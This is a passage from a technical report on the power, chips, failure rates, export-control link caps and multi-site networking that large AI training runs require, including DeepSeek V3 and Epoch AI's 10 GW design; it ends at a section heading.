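At 1.4 kW per chip, they need about 47 MW.

The 35 percent figure is slightly cautious. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent, and at its 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 29,000 chips would be enough. The 1.4 kW figure is less certain. NVIDIA rates the chip alone at up to 700 W, which leaves half for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a facility's peak power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times that of its computing equipment. At that ratio, 1.4 kW leaves only 1.0 to 1.2 kW for the chip and its share of the server and network, which may be too low at full load. At 1.8 kW per chip, the site would need 60 MW.

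The choice of chip makes a much bigger difference. At the same utilisation, the run would take about 8,300 Rubin GPUs in 115 racks, drawing 21 MW. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout and, optimistically, still 35 percent utilisation, it would take 1,900 GPUs in 27 racks, drawing about 5 MW (arithmetic). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs tens of thousands of chips only on older hardware.

Frontier runs have also grown. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. On the assumptions above, a run of that size would need 167,000 H100s and 234 MW.

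The largest sites now operating could handle many such runs at once. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and other public evidence. Its figures for late November 2026 give the power capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling, and the computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it.

| Site | Owner | Computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
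|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The 10²⁶ FLOP run would use about 3 percent of Colossus 2's power, and the site has enough computing power for 44 such runs at once. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so comparisons like this go out of date quickly.

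The order of the sites is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and in early November it still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them, so a site is not necessarily a single training cluster. Companies may also divide a site among many jobs, including running finished models. The table therefore shows how much hardware each site has, and the largest synchronous run there could use considerably less.

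### Failures

In a synchronous run, "if any one chip fails, computation stops," Google's Amin Vahdat said in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and more than half to the GPUs and their memory. Meta also interrupted the run 47 times on purpose, for example to update software.

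Individual chips were quite reliable, averaging one unexpected interruption per chip in almost six years across the 16,384 chips. If faults occur independently, the average time between interruptions to the whole run is the average time per chip divided by the number of chips. By this calculation, at Meta's rate, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about every two days and a run on 100,000 chips about every half hour.

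To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and the optimiser's numbers) and restarts from the latest one after a fault. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Llama 3 405B takes up 4.9 TB. Meta's storage system could write 2 TB per second, enough to save a checkpoint in a few seconds. Meta lost less than a tenth of the 54 days, which averages less than 19 minutes per unexpected interruption. If a run stopped every half hour, delays of 19 minutes would take up more than a third of the chips' time. Very large runs therefore need faster recovery, or training methods that let the other chips carry on after a fault.

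Recovery does not usually require a technician. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. ServeTheHome reports that the optical switches in Google's TPU 8t system can disconnect a failed chip and connect a spare, after which the run resumes from a checkpoint. According to TechTarget, Google aims for more than 97 percent productive time, with the system working around failures without human intervention.

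Somebody still has to repair the hardware before the spares run out. At Meta's rate, the 33,000 H100s in the example above would have about 12 hardware faults a day, or more than 1,200 over 100 days. If each fault disabled an eight-chip server and nobody repaired them, about 30 percent of the servers would be out of action by the end. This estimate is pessimistic, because a restart clears some faults and a few bad servers may cause several each. An unstaffed site could probably finish the run if its owner installed enough extra servers, but employing technicians would be cheaper.

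New clusters need even more attention. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's networking equipment, reports that a significant share of the cables in a new cluster malfunction, sometimes because dust from the construction site gets onto the optical connectors. Operators switch off the bad links until someone fixes them, which leaves some parts of the network with much less capacity than others. Companies are also in a hurry to get new clusters running. The first Colossus reached full capacity in four months, whereas conventional data centres can grow over one or two years.

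Poor cooling makes failures more common. According to ServeTheHome, Google told the Hot Chips conference that chemical wear in chips roughly doubles with every 10 to 15 °C rise in temperature, and it has started to cool the optical components in the TPU 8t with liquid as well. A large site can spread the cost of good cooling, spare parts and a permanent repair team over many chips. Owners of many small sites would have to provide these at each one or send technicians between them.

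### Physical limits and convenience

Fast signals can travel only a limited distance along copper, and 33,000 chips need power and cooling wherever they are housed. The speed of light is only a minor constraint within a building. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through fibre, so it crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond. In Meta's layout, each chip took part in 512 tensor-parallel exchanges per step. Even if every exchange needed 14 consecutive messages across the full hall, the travel time would add less than 4 milliseconds to a six-second step (512 × 14 × 0.5 microseconds). NVIDIA keeps these exchanges within a rack because copper is cheaper to run and more reliable than today's optical links.

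The racks can be in different buildings. The network between them already uses fibre over longer distances, and according to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings. Chips also do not need equally fast connections to all other chips. Meta gave each group of 3,072 chips a network that let them all communicate at full speed, but provided only a seventh of that capacity between groups, even though they were in the same building. Training still ran well because Meta arranged the work to keep most traffic within a group.

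Companies have other reasons to prefer one campus. Epoch AI points out that a network between sites adds points of failure and complicates scheduling and checkpoints, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus also suits any training method, including future ones that might need more communication than today's.

Electricity is the main reason to spread chips across several sites. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, and xAI and Meta have used their own generators to avoid the wait. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers in different places, because one that left or went bankrupt would be easier to replace. Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at one site and use several distant sites only when they have no other option.

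The largest projects could soon need more power than a single site can supply. But many sites can supply 47 MW, so the owner of a run that size would have little reason to divide it among several, except perhaps to hide it.

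## Which chips can be used, and what happened when export rules capped their links

Someone who wanted to train a large model without attracting attention might consider gaming GPUs, which are easier to buy than H100s because shops sell them to anyone. They do the same kind of arithmetic as an H100, but their main drawback is that they lack fast links. US export rules offer another way to judge how much links matter. For about a year, companies in China could buy NVIDIA's best chips only in versions with slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

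### What a chip needs besides arithmetic speed

A training chip needs memory that is both large and fast. An H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but reads only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it has to perform about 300 operations per byte to avoid waiting for data. Training usually reaches this ratio because each weight, once read, can be used for thousands of tokens. Memory size is the harder problem, because the less memory each chip has, the more chips have to share the model and the more data they have to exchange.

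The ports for fast links are part of the chip, so a buyer cannot add them later. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have NVLink ports, but the company dropped them from its gaming cards after the RTX 3090 generation of 2020. Newer gaming cards communicate only through PCI Express, the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of the computer.

Fast ports also need equally fast switches, which are expensive. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the hardware behind the model, estimates that a network for up to 16,384 chips costs about $4,400 per chip. Connecting up to 65,536 chips takes a third layer of switches and raises the cost to about $7,500 per chip.

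Software affects how much of a link's rated speed a training run gets. Zhao and colleagues found that Ethernet's default routing often sends several streams of training data down the same link, which causes severe congestion. DeepSeek wrote its own communication library for exchanges between a model's experts, and it moves more than 40 GB/s over links rated at 50 GB/s.

### Why gaming GPUs make a poor cluster

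The table compares the RTX 5090, a powerful gaming GPU that NVIDIA launched in January 2025, with an H100, using NVIDIA's specifications and one-way link speeds. The H100's price is approximate because reported prices vary widely.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 210 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
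| Fastest link to other GPUs | 450 GB/s (NVLink) | 64 GB/s (PCI Express) |
| Power | 700 W | 575 W |
| Price | about $30,000 | $1,999 at launch |

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, costs about $10 per trillion operations per second, a third as much as the H100. If only arithmetic counted, about 77,000 of them could match Meta's 16,384 H100s, at a cost of $154 million instead of $490 million.

The cost of the network cancels out the saving from using gaming cards. Connecting them at $7,500 per card would add about $580 million, and the network would still be slightly too small. The total would be over $730 million, compared with about $560 million for the H100s and their simpler network. The gaming cards would also draw 44 MW instead of 11 MW, not counting the rest of the servers (all calculated). Sharing each network connection among several cards could save money, but each card would get less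 bandwidth.

The larger cluster would also be slower. Because Meta's batch could not grow much, about 38 gaming cards would have to work on each sequence instead of eight H100s. With tensor parallelism, each card would receive about 270 GB per step, because this traffic hardly depends on how many chips share a layer. Receiving it would take 4.2 seconds at 64 GB/s, compared with half a second over NVLink, and would lengthen a six-second step to about ten seconds. The step would actually take longer, because 38 cards would not fit in one server and much of the traffic would have to use the network. Using more pipeline stages would reduce the traffic, but with 76 stages and 16 microbatches the cards would be idle about 80 percent of the time, unless a better schedule reduced this.

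An owner could also accept a slower run. With 16,384 gaming cards in Meta's layout, each step would take about 30 seconds, with only about four of those spent on tensor-parallel traffic. Training Llama 3 would then take around eleven months, assuming the model fitted into the cards' smaller memory, which would be tight. A large run on gaming GPUs is therefore possible but slow or expensive, and the owner would still have to buy many thousands of cards.

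### Link speed in US export rules

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips with a performance score of at least 4,800 and links that carried at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, was covered, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The link condition was presumably meant to exempt chips that are fast on their own but hard to combine.

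A chip was exempt from the rule if it fell below any one threshold, and NVIDIA chose to reduce link bandwidth. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600, and then the H800, an H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use but AI training does not, but it kept the H100's full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report that it performed 432 trillion useful operations per second at 43.7 percent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 988 trillion, the same as the H100's.

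The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition a year later. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The US government had thus concluded that slower links did not hinder training enough, although it published no measurements to support this. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the old rule's effects. In one confusing passage of the published rule, the Bureau tells a commenter that it is keeping the link parameter, but the new thresholds do not include it, and both the press release and the law firm Baker McKenzie describe it as removed.

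The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area. A chip with half the area and half the performance score has the same density, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by selling two small chips instead of a large one. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800. But the H800 scores about 15,800, more than three times the basic performance threshold, so removing the link condition was enough to restrict it.

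The density threshold targets small data-centre chips, which can have fast links. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if they score below 4,800. Exporters of some faster gaming chips could notify the Bureau instead of applying for a licence. This lenient treatment fits the view that gaming GPUs are hard to combine.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite compromise, keeping the H100's full 900 GB/s links but only about 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The government had made link speed a criterion again, but in an instruction to one company rather than in the general rule. It has since changed its policy on individual chips more than once.

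As of late 2026, the general rule still defines restricted chips by total performance and performance density, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A rule issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

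The new rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", apparently regardless of how fast the links are. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would score about 32 million, well over the limit. But 750 H100s, at the same speed per chip, could complete V3's pretraining in about five months, so the limit would not stop a customer willing to wait that long from training a model of that size.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on capped chips

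DeepSeek ran its H800s in servers of eight. Inside a server, the capped NVLink carried 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Each chip also had its own 50 GB/s InfiniBand connection to other servers. Meta's H100s had equally fast links between servers, so the export rule slowed only the links inside the server.

Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. DeepSeek instead split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Tokens therefore had to cross the network to reach the experts and return. Without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

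DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. Each expert layer has 256 experts, 32 on each server, and the router picks eight per token. Without this limit, those eight could be on eight different servers, and the token would have to cross the network eight times. To stay within the limit, the router adds up the scores of the two best-suited experts on each server, selects the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the eight experts from those. The chip then sends the token once to each server that holds a chosen expert, where the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the experts. This saves up to half the network traffic, but a token cannot always reach the eight experts that suit it best.

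The engineers also reduced traffic by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, half the size of the usual 16-bit ones. Only the results come back in 16 bits. They tested a more accurate 8-bit format of their own but did not use it, because converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100 percent overhead to the exchange.

To hide the remaining communication, DeepSeek developed a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It pairs one microbatch's forward pass with another's backward pass. While a chip computes for one, it sends and receives tokens for the other. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends, so DeepSeek had to store two copies of the weights. In a typical step of 19.9 seconds, the pipeline still left the chips idle for 2.1 seconds.

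Moving data also used some of the chips' processing power. An H800 has 132 processor cores, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of them, or 15 percent, for communication. These cores passed tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. DeepSeek wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level NVIDIA instruction language, to keep this work from slowing the other cores. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips have separate hardware for these tasks.

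| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million. This excludes earlier research and test runs, so it is not what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024.

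DeepSeek's 43.7 percent utilisation is slightly higher than Meta's 38 to 43 percent, but this doesn't show that the slower links had no effect. DeepSeek measured utilisation against the chip's 16-bit peak, although it did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which the chip can do twice as fast. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation would be about 22 percent (calculated). Not all of the gap is due to communication, because some of the calculations still used more bits.

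### Huawei's larger groups of weaker chips

Huawei, the main Chinese supplier of AI chips, makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers, which fill 12 racks, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for the system, describes one level of switches that connects the eight chips in each server and another that connects the servers. Each chip has 128 GB of memory, more than an H100, and can read it at 3,200 GB/s, almost as fast as an H100 reads its own.

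The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the links on each chip in Huawei's system carry 350 GB/s in each direction. That is between the H800's 200 GB/s and the H100's 450 GB/s, but Huawei's links connect 384 chips instead of eight. Copper cannot carry signals that fast across 12 racks, so Huawei connects the servers with optical links.

SemiAnalysis estimated that the system draws about 560 kW, roughly four times as much as NVIDIA's Blackwell NVL72, for 1.7 times the arithmetic speed. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy. The optical cables probably account for a small part of the power. At 15 W per 800 Gbit/s cable, the figure derived earlier from Microsoft's claims, they would use about 50 W of the 1,460 W per chip. Most of the extra power probably goes to the less efficient chips. The earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, would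 take about 42,000 Ascend 910Cs and 62 MW before cooling, if they also reached 35 percent utilisation. A developer with enough electricity could run these chips, but the site would be larger and easier to notice than one with NVIDIA's newest chips.

A large group of well-connected chips is especially useful for running mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the expert exchange for one layer takes about 121 microseconds over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand but only 7 over the links in an NVL72. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek generates text with V3 on groups of 144 H800s in 18 servers. A group of that size would fit inside one CloudMatrix384.

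Ascend chips can also train large models. In 2025, Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation. They described it as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, although this too was a developer's assessment of its own model.

### How much the slower links mattered

The slower links made engineering harder for DeepSeek but did not stop it from training a strong model. The clearest effect of the cap was that DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism. The extra engineering was only partly due to the export rule. The limit of four servers per token, the 8-bit messages and DualPipe mainly deal with traffic between servers, and DeepSeek would have faced the same problem with H100s, whose NVLink also connected only eight chips.

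The cap was also mild. If Meta had trained Llama 3 on H800s without changing its layout, the tensor-parallel traffic would have taken 1.2 seconds per step instead of 0.5, making each step about 11 percent longer (calculated from rated speeds). The capped links were still more than 25,000 times as fast as a 60 Mbit/s household connection. V3 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of much lower caps, such as those proposed to verify that nobody is training a model.

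V3 was also a small run by the standards of the largest developers. It used less than a tenth of Llama 3's computation, and Zhao and colleagues note that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A larger run on H800s might have had problems that did not arise with V3's 2,048 chips.

Link speed may not have been one of them. Adding replicas hardly changes the traffic per chip, and DeepSeek argues that its method would work for larger models as long as computation and communication grow in proportion. But a much larger cluster would eventually reach the critical batch size, and more chips would then have to share each sequence. DeepSeek had designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which suggests that chip supply limited the size of its cluster more than link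 speed did.

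## How far a synchronous run can spread before communication slows it

Meta trained Llama 3 in a single building. A company that cannot get enough power in one place could split a run between several sites, each with its own replicas of the model, and combine all the gradients at every step. How much this slows training depends on how long a step lasts. A quarter of a second spent exchanging gradients hardly matters if the chips calculate for 20 seconds in between, but it would slow training severely if they calculated for only a tenth of a second. The length of a step depends largely on the critical batch size.

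### Critical batch size and the time available per step

Training software estimates each gradient from a sample of text, and a larger batch gives a more precise estimate. While batches are small, doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so the total number of tokens stays about the same. Once the estimate is precise enough, adding tokens to the batch barely changes the next weight update, and the number of steps hardly falls further.

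Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this trade-off with a curve that other researchers proposed in 2018. Two formulas follow from it:

tokens = *D* × (1 + *B*/*C*)

steps = *S* × (1 + *C*/*B*)

Here *B* is the batch size and *C* is the critical batch size. *D* is the fewest tokens that could reach the target loss with any batch size, and *S* is the fewest steps. A run at the critical batch size needs 2*D* tokens and 2*S* steps. Making the batch four times as large cuts the steps to 1.25*S* but raises the tokens to 5*D*. This uses 2.5 times as much computation to save three-eighths of the steps, so the critical batch size is a sensible upper limit.

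With the batch size capped, the number of tokens determines the number of steps, and the deadline determines how long each step can take:

time per step = training time × batch size / training tokens.

Calculation and any communication that does not overlap with it both have to fit into this time.

The cap rises as runs get larger. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also attributes most of the growth to the number of tokens. The critical batch size also grows during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, started with small batches and enlarged them during training. They trained a billion-weight model in 43 percent fewer steps than the original run, with a slightly lower loss.

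However, the batch grows only with roughly the square root of the number of tokens, according to Epoch AI's summary of findings by Bergsma and colleagues. A run with 100 times as many tokens could use batches 10 times as large, but it would still need 10 times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, it would have to complete each step in a tenth of the time. Larger runs therefore leave less time for communication at each step.

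### A design for 10 GW over 23 sites

In 2025, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run to test whether this would prevent companies from training over long distances. The run would need 10 GW, far more than any single site has today. Epoch AI imagined a data centre next to each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, which have roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. The plants only indicate where power might be available, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular ones could supply that much.

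| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.7 million, in 51,000 racks | NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, 196 kW per rack including cooling |
| Computation | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic at 30 percent utilisation |
| Model | 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion used per token | Mixture of experts, about as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens | 500 tokens per active weight |
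| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens | Critical batch size extrapolated from *Power Lines* |
| Steps | 1.8 million | Training data divided by batch |
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds | 100 days divided by steps |

The sites use data parallelism and combine their gradients over a ring of fibre 4,800 km long. Epoch AI wanted this exchange to take at most 250 milliseconds, or about 5 percent of a step. Within that limit, it would add no more than five days to the 100-day run, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

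Travel time accounts for part of the exchange. For an all-reduce that runs in both directions at once, it is about 24 milliseconds, the time light takes to go around the ring once. The switches add less than a millisecond in total.

Sending the data takes longer. A gradient for 72 trillion weights at 16 bits each is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million billion bits. Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, so sending the gradient would take about 190 milliseconds and the whole exchange about 220 milliseconds.

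A link of that speed has the capacity of 100 million household lines uploading at 60 Mbit/s, or 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Each stretch of the ring needs about 120 pairs of fibres. Laying them underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself about $6,700, so the ring costs roughly $290 million. Switches add $120 million, bringing the total to $410 million. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

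The batch size is the least certain number in the design. One of the larger models in *Power Lines* had 3.3 billion weights and trained on about 100 billion tokens, so Epoch AI extrapolates about 20,000-fold. The batch size also depends on how the critical batch size is defined. Zhang and colleagues (2024) put it at the point where a run needs 20 percent more tokens than the minimum, and Bergsma and colleagues put it at 100 percent more. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* quotes Zhang and colleagues' fitted formula, which gives a batch of about 280 million tokens for this run. Each step would then last 1.2 seconds, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds would add 18 percent to that time (calculated). The owner could reduce this by laying more fibre or by overlapping the exchange with calculation.

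A batch of 1.1 billion tokens also wastes computation, since by the formula above the run would need twice the minimum number of tokens. But finishing in 100 days would require this extra computation even at a single 10 GW site.

Epoch AI also points out that running fibre between sites across several states would require many permits. But supplying a single 10 GW site with electricity would be difficult, because even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to prefer several linked sites for projects above 10 GW. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have already passed one gigawatt.

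### Runs across buildings and regions

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that the company used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4 and has continued to run jobs on that scale. The links between the buildings have a third to an eighth of the capacity that the chips would need to communicate at full speed. Meta therefore uses data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between the zones of each building, and tensor, context and expert parallelism within a zone. About 11 percent of the traffic travels between buildings.

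These buildings are probably quite close together, because 99% of messages between them arrive within 85 microseconds, and light travels only 17 km through fibre in that time. Inside a building, the equivalent figure is 40 microseconds. Meta expects its next models to need millions of chips, more than one location can power, so it is planning for regions more than 200 km apart.

To prepare for this, Li and colleagues built a test system of H100 clusters connected by spools of up to 500 km of fibre. They found that the best way to divide a run depends on the model, because gradient traffic grows as developers add experts, while pipeline traffic stays the same. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion weights and 128 experts, tested over links with a sixteenth of full capacity, splitting pipeline stages between clusters was 49 percent faster than splitting replicas between them. For an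 ordinary model with 17 billion weights, splitting replicas was 28 percent faster, though only with a large enough batch. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight model is an extreme case of a mixture-of-experts model, which is why its design needs so much fibre.

Distance also adds delay and packet loss. In a simulation with a one-millisecond delay between buildings, training slowed severely when 1,024 chips exchanged gradients in a single ring, because each message carried so little data that the delay made up most of the transfer time. Combining gradients within each site first and sending only the result over the long link can avoid much of this slowdown. Li and colleagues report that the packet loss rate between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside a building, and the standard recovery method resends everything after the lost packet.

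According to Epoch AI, Google also used data parallelism between the buildings in its Gemini 2.5 run. Based on the likely size of the run, Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, perhaps all on one campus, drawing 20 to 200 MW in total.

NVIDIA has tested a much longer distance. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Each site combined its own gradients before exchanging them with the other, and the software sent them in pieces while the chips were still calculating. Utilisation fell only from 51 to 49 percent. NVIDIA does not give the bandwidth between the sites or the length of the test, and it sells the equipment for such runs, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's calculations. Model quality should not suffer, since the replicas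 still combine their gradients at every step.

The test also suggests that fibre routes can be longer than distances on the map. A message took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, long enough for light to cover about 2,100 km of fibre in each direction. If the fibre in Epoch AI's design were twice as long as planned, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, still within the target. The network would cost about $700 million, still less than 1 percent of the construction cost (calculated).

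Microsoft is building permanent connections of this kind. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and dedicated fibre links it to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company uses distant sites because of the availability of land and power, and that they work together on a single training job.

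Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that companies would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft also wants to use the link to distribute pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among its sites. These jobs can run separately, so the fibre alone is not evidence of a synchronous run over 1,100 km.

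By 2026, suppliers treated such runs as a regular market. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric*, a marketing page last updated in August, recommends the company's Spectrum-XGS network equipment for joining distant data centres into one training cluster.

### The ceiling on a three-month run

Communication can slow a large run even when the chips are close together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that all the chips were in one cluster and calculated how large a three-month run could become before communication slowed it down.

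Doing more computation in the same time takes more chips. The model and the batch do not grow fast enough to keep them all busy, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Smaller pieces require more data movement per operation. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with side *d* takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only 3*d*² numbers in and out of memory. Halving *d* reduces the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. At some point the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

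Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, on H100s in servers of eight, utilisation falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain once a synchronous training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An owner could still do a larger run by buying more chips, but would get less computation from each one.

Latency sets a stricter limit. Epoch AI gives a simple derivation. A common rule of thumb is to train a model with *N* weights on 20*N* tokens, which takes 20*N*/*B* steps. In each step, the data passes forwards and backwards through *L* layers, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. If every multiplication takes at least a time *t* because of delays inside and between chips, a step cannot be shorter than 4*Lt*. For a total training time *T*, this means

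*N* ≤ *T* × *B* / (80 × *L* × *t*).

If training lasts three months, with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and delays of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, in steps of about 4 milliseconds. Adding chips would not help, because they would all be waiting for the same sequence of operations.

Epoch AI's 10 GW design, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is above the efficiency limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The two results are compatible, partly because the design covers only traffic between sites. It assumes that companies have already solved coordination within each site, where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect trouble. The design therefore shows that long-distance links need not be the bottleneck, but not that the whole run would reach 30 percent utilisation.

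The assumptions differ as well. The efficiency limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse models, and the 10 GW design uses a sparse model. The design also connects its chips with fast links in groups of 72 instead of groups of eight.

Batch size probably matters most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch grows only with the sixth root of the computation. Their simplest estimates use a batch of 4 million tokens, compared with 1.1 billion in the 10 GW design. Their limit rises roughly with the square of the batch size. When Epoch AI replaced their assumption with the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues had measured, the limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 60 times the size of the 10 GW run.

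### Whether newer hardware has raised the ceiling

Newer chips do not always raise the limit. In simulations by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the H100 had a slightly lower limit for dense models than the older A100, because its arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and link bandwidth.

| H100 system | Limit for dense models (FLOP) | Limit for sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
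| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

NVIDIA's 72-chip racks are a step towards NVLink speed between all chips, so their limit for dense models is probably between 2 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This range is rough because newer chips also calculate faster and so need faster links.

The latency limit has probably risen much less. According to Epoch AI, latency improved more slowly than any other relevant feature of NVIDIA's chips between 2017 and 2024. Larger batches or models with fewer layers would raise this limit more easily than better hardware, if they work as well.

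None of these limits restricts today's developers much. Under the earlier assumptions, even a 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would reach about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a quarter of the lowest limit in the table.

### Splitting a run the size of Llama 3

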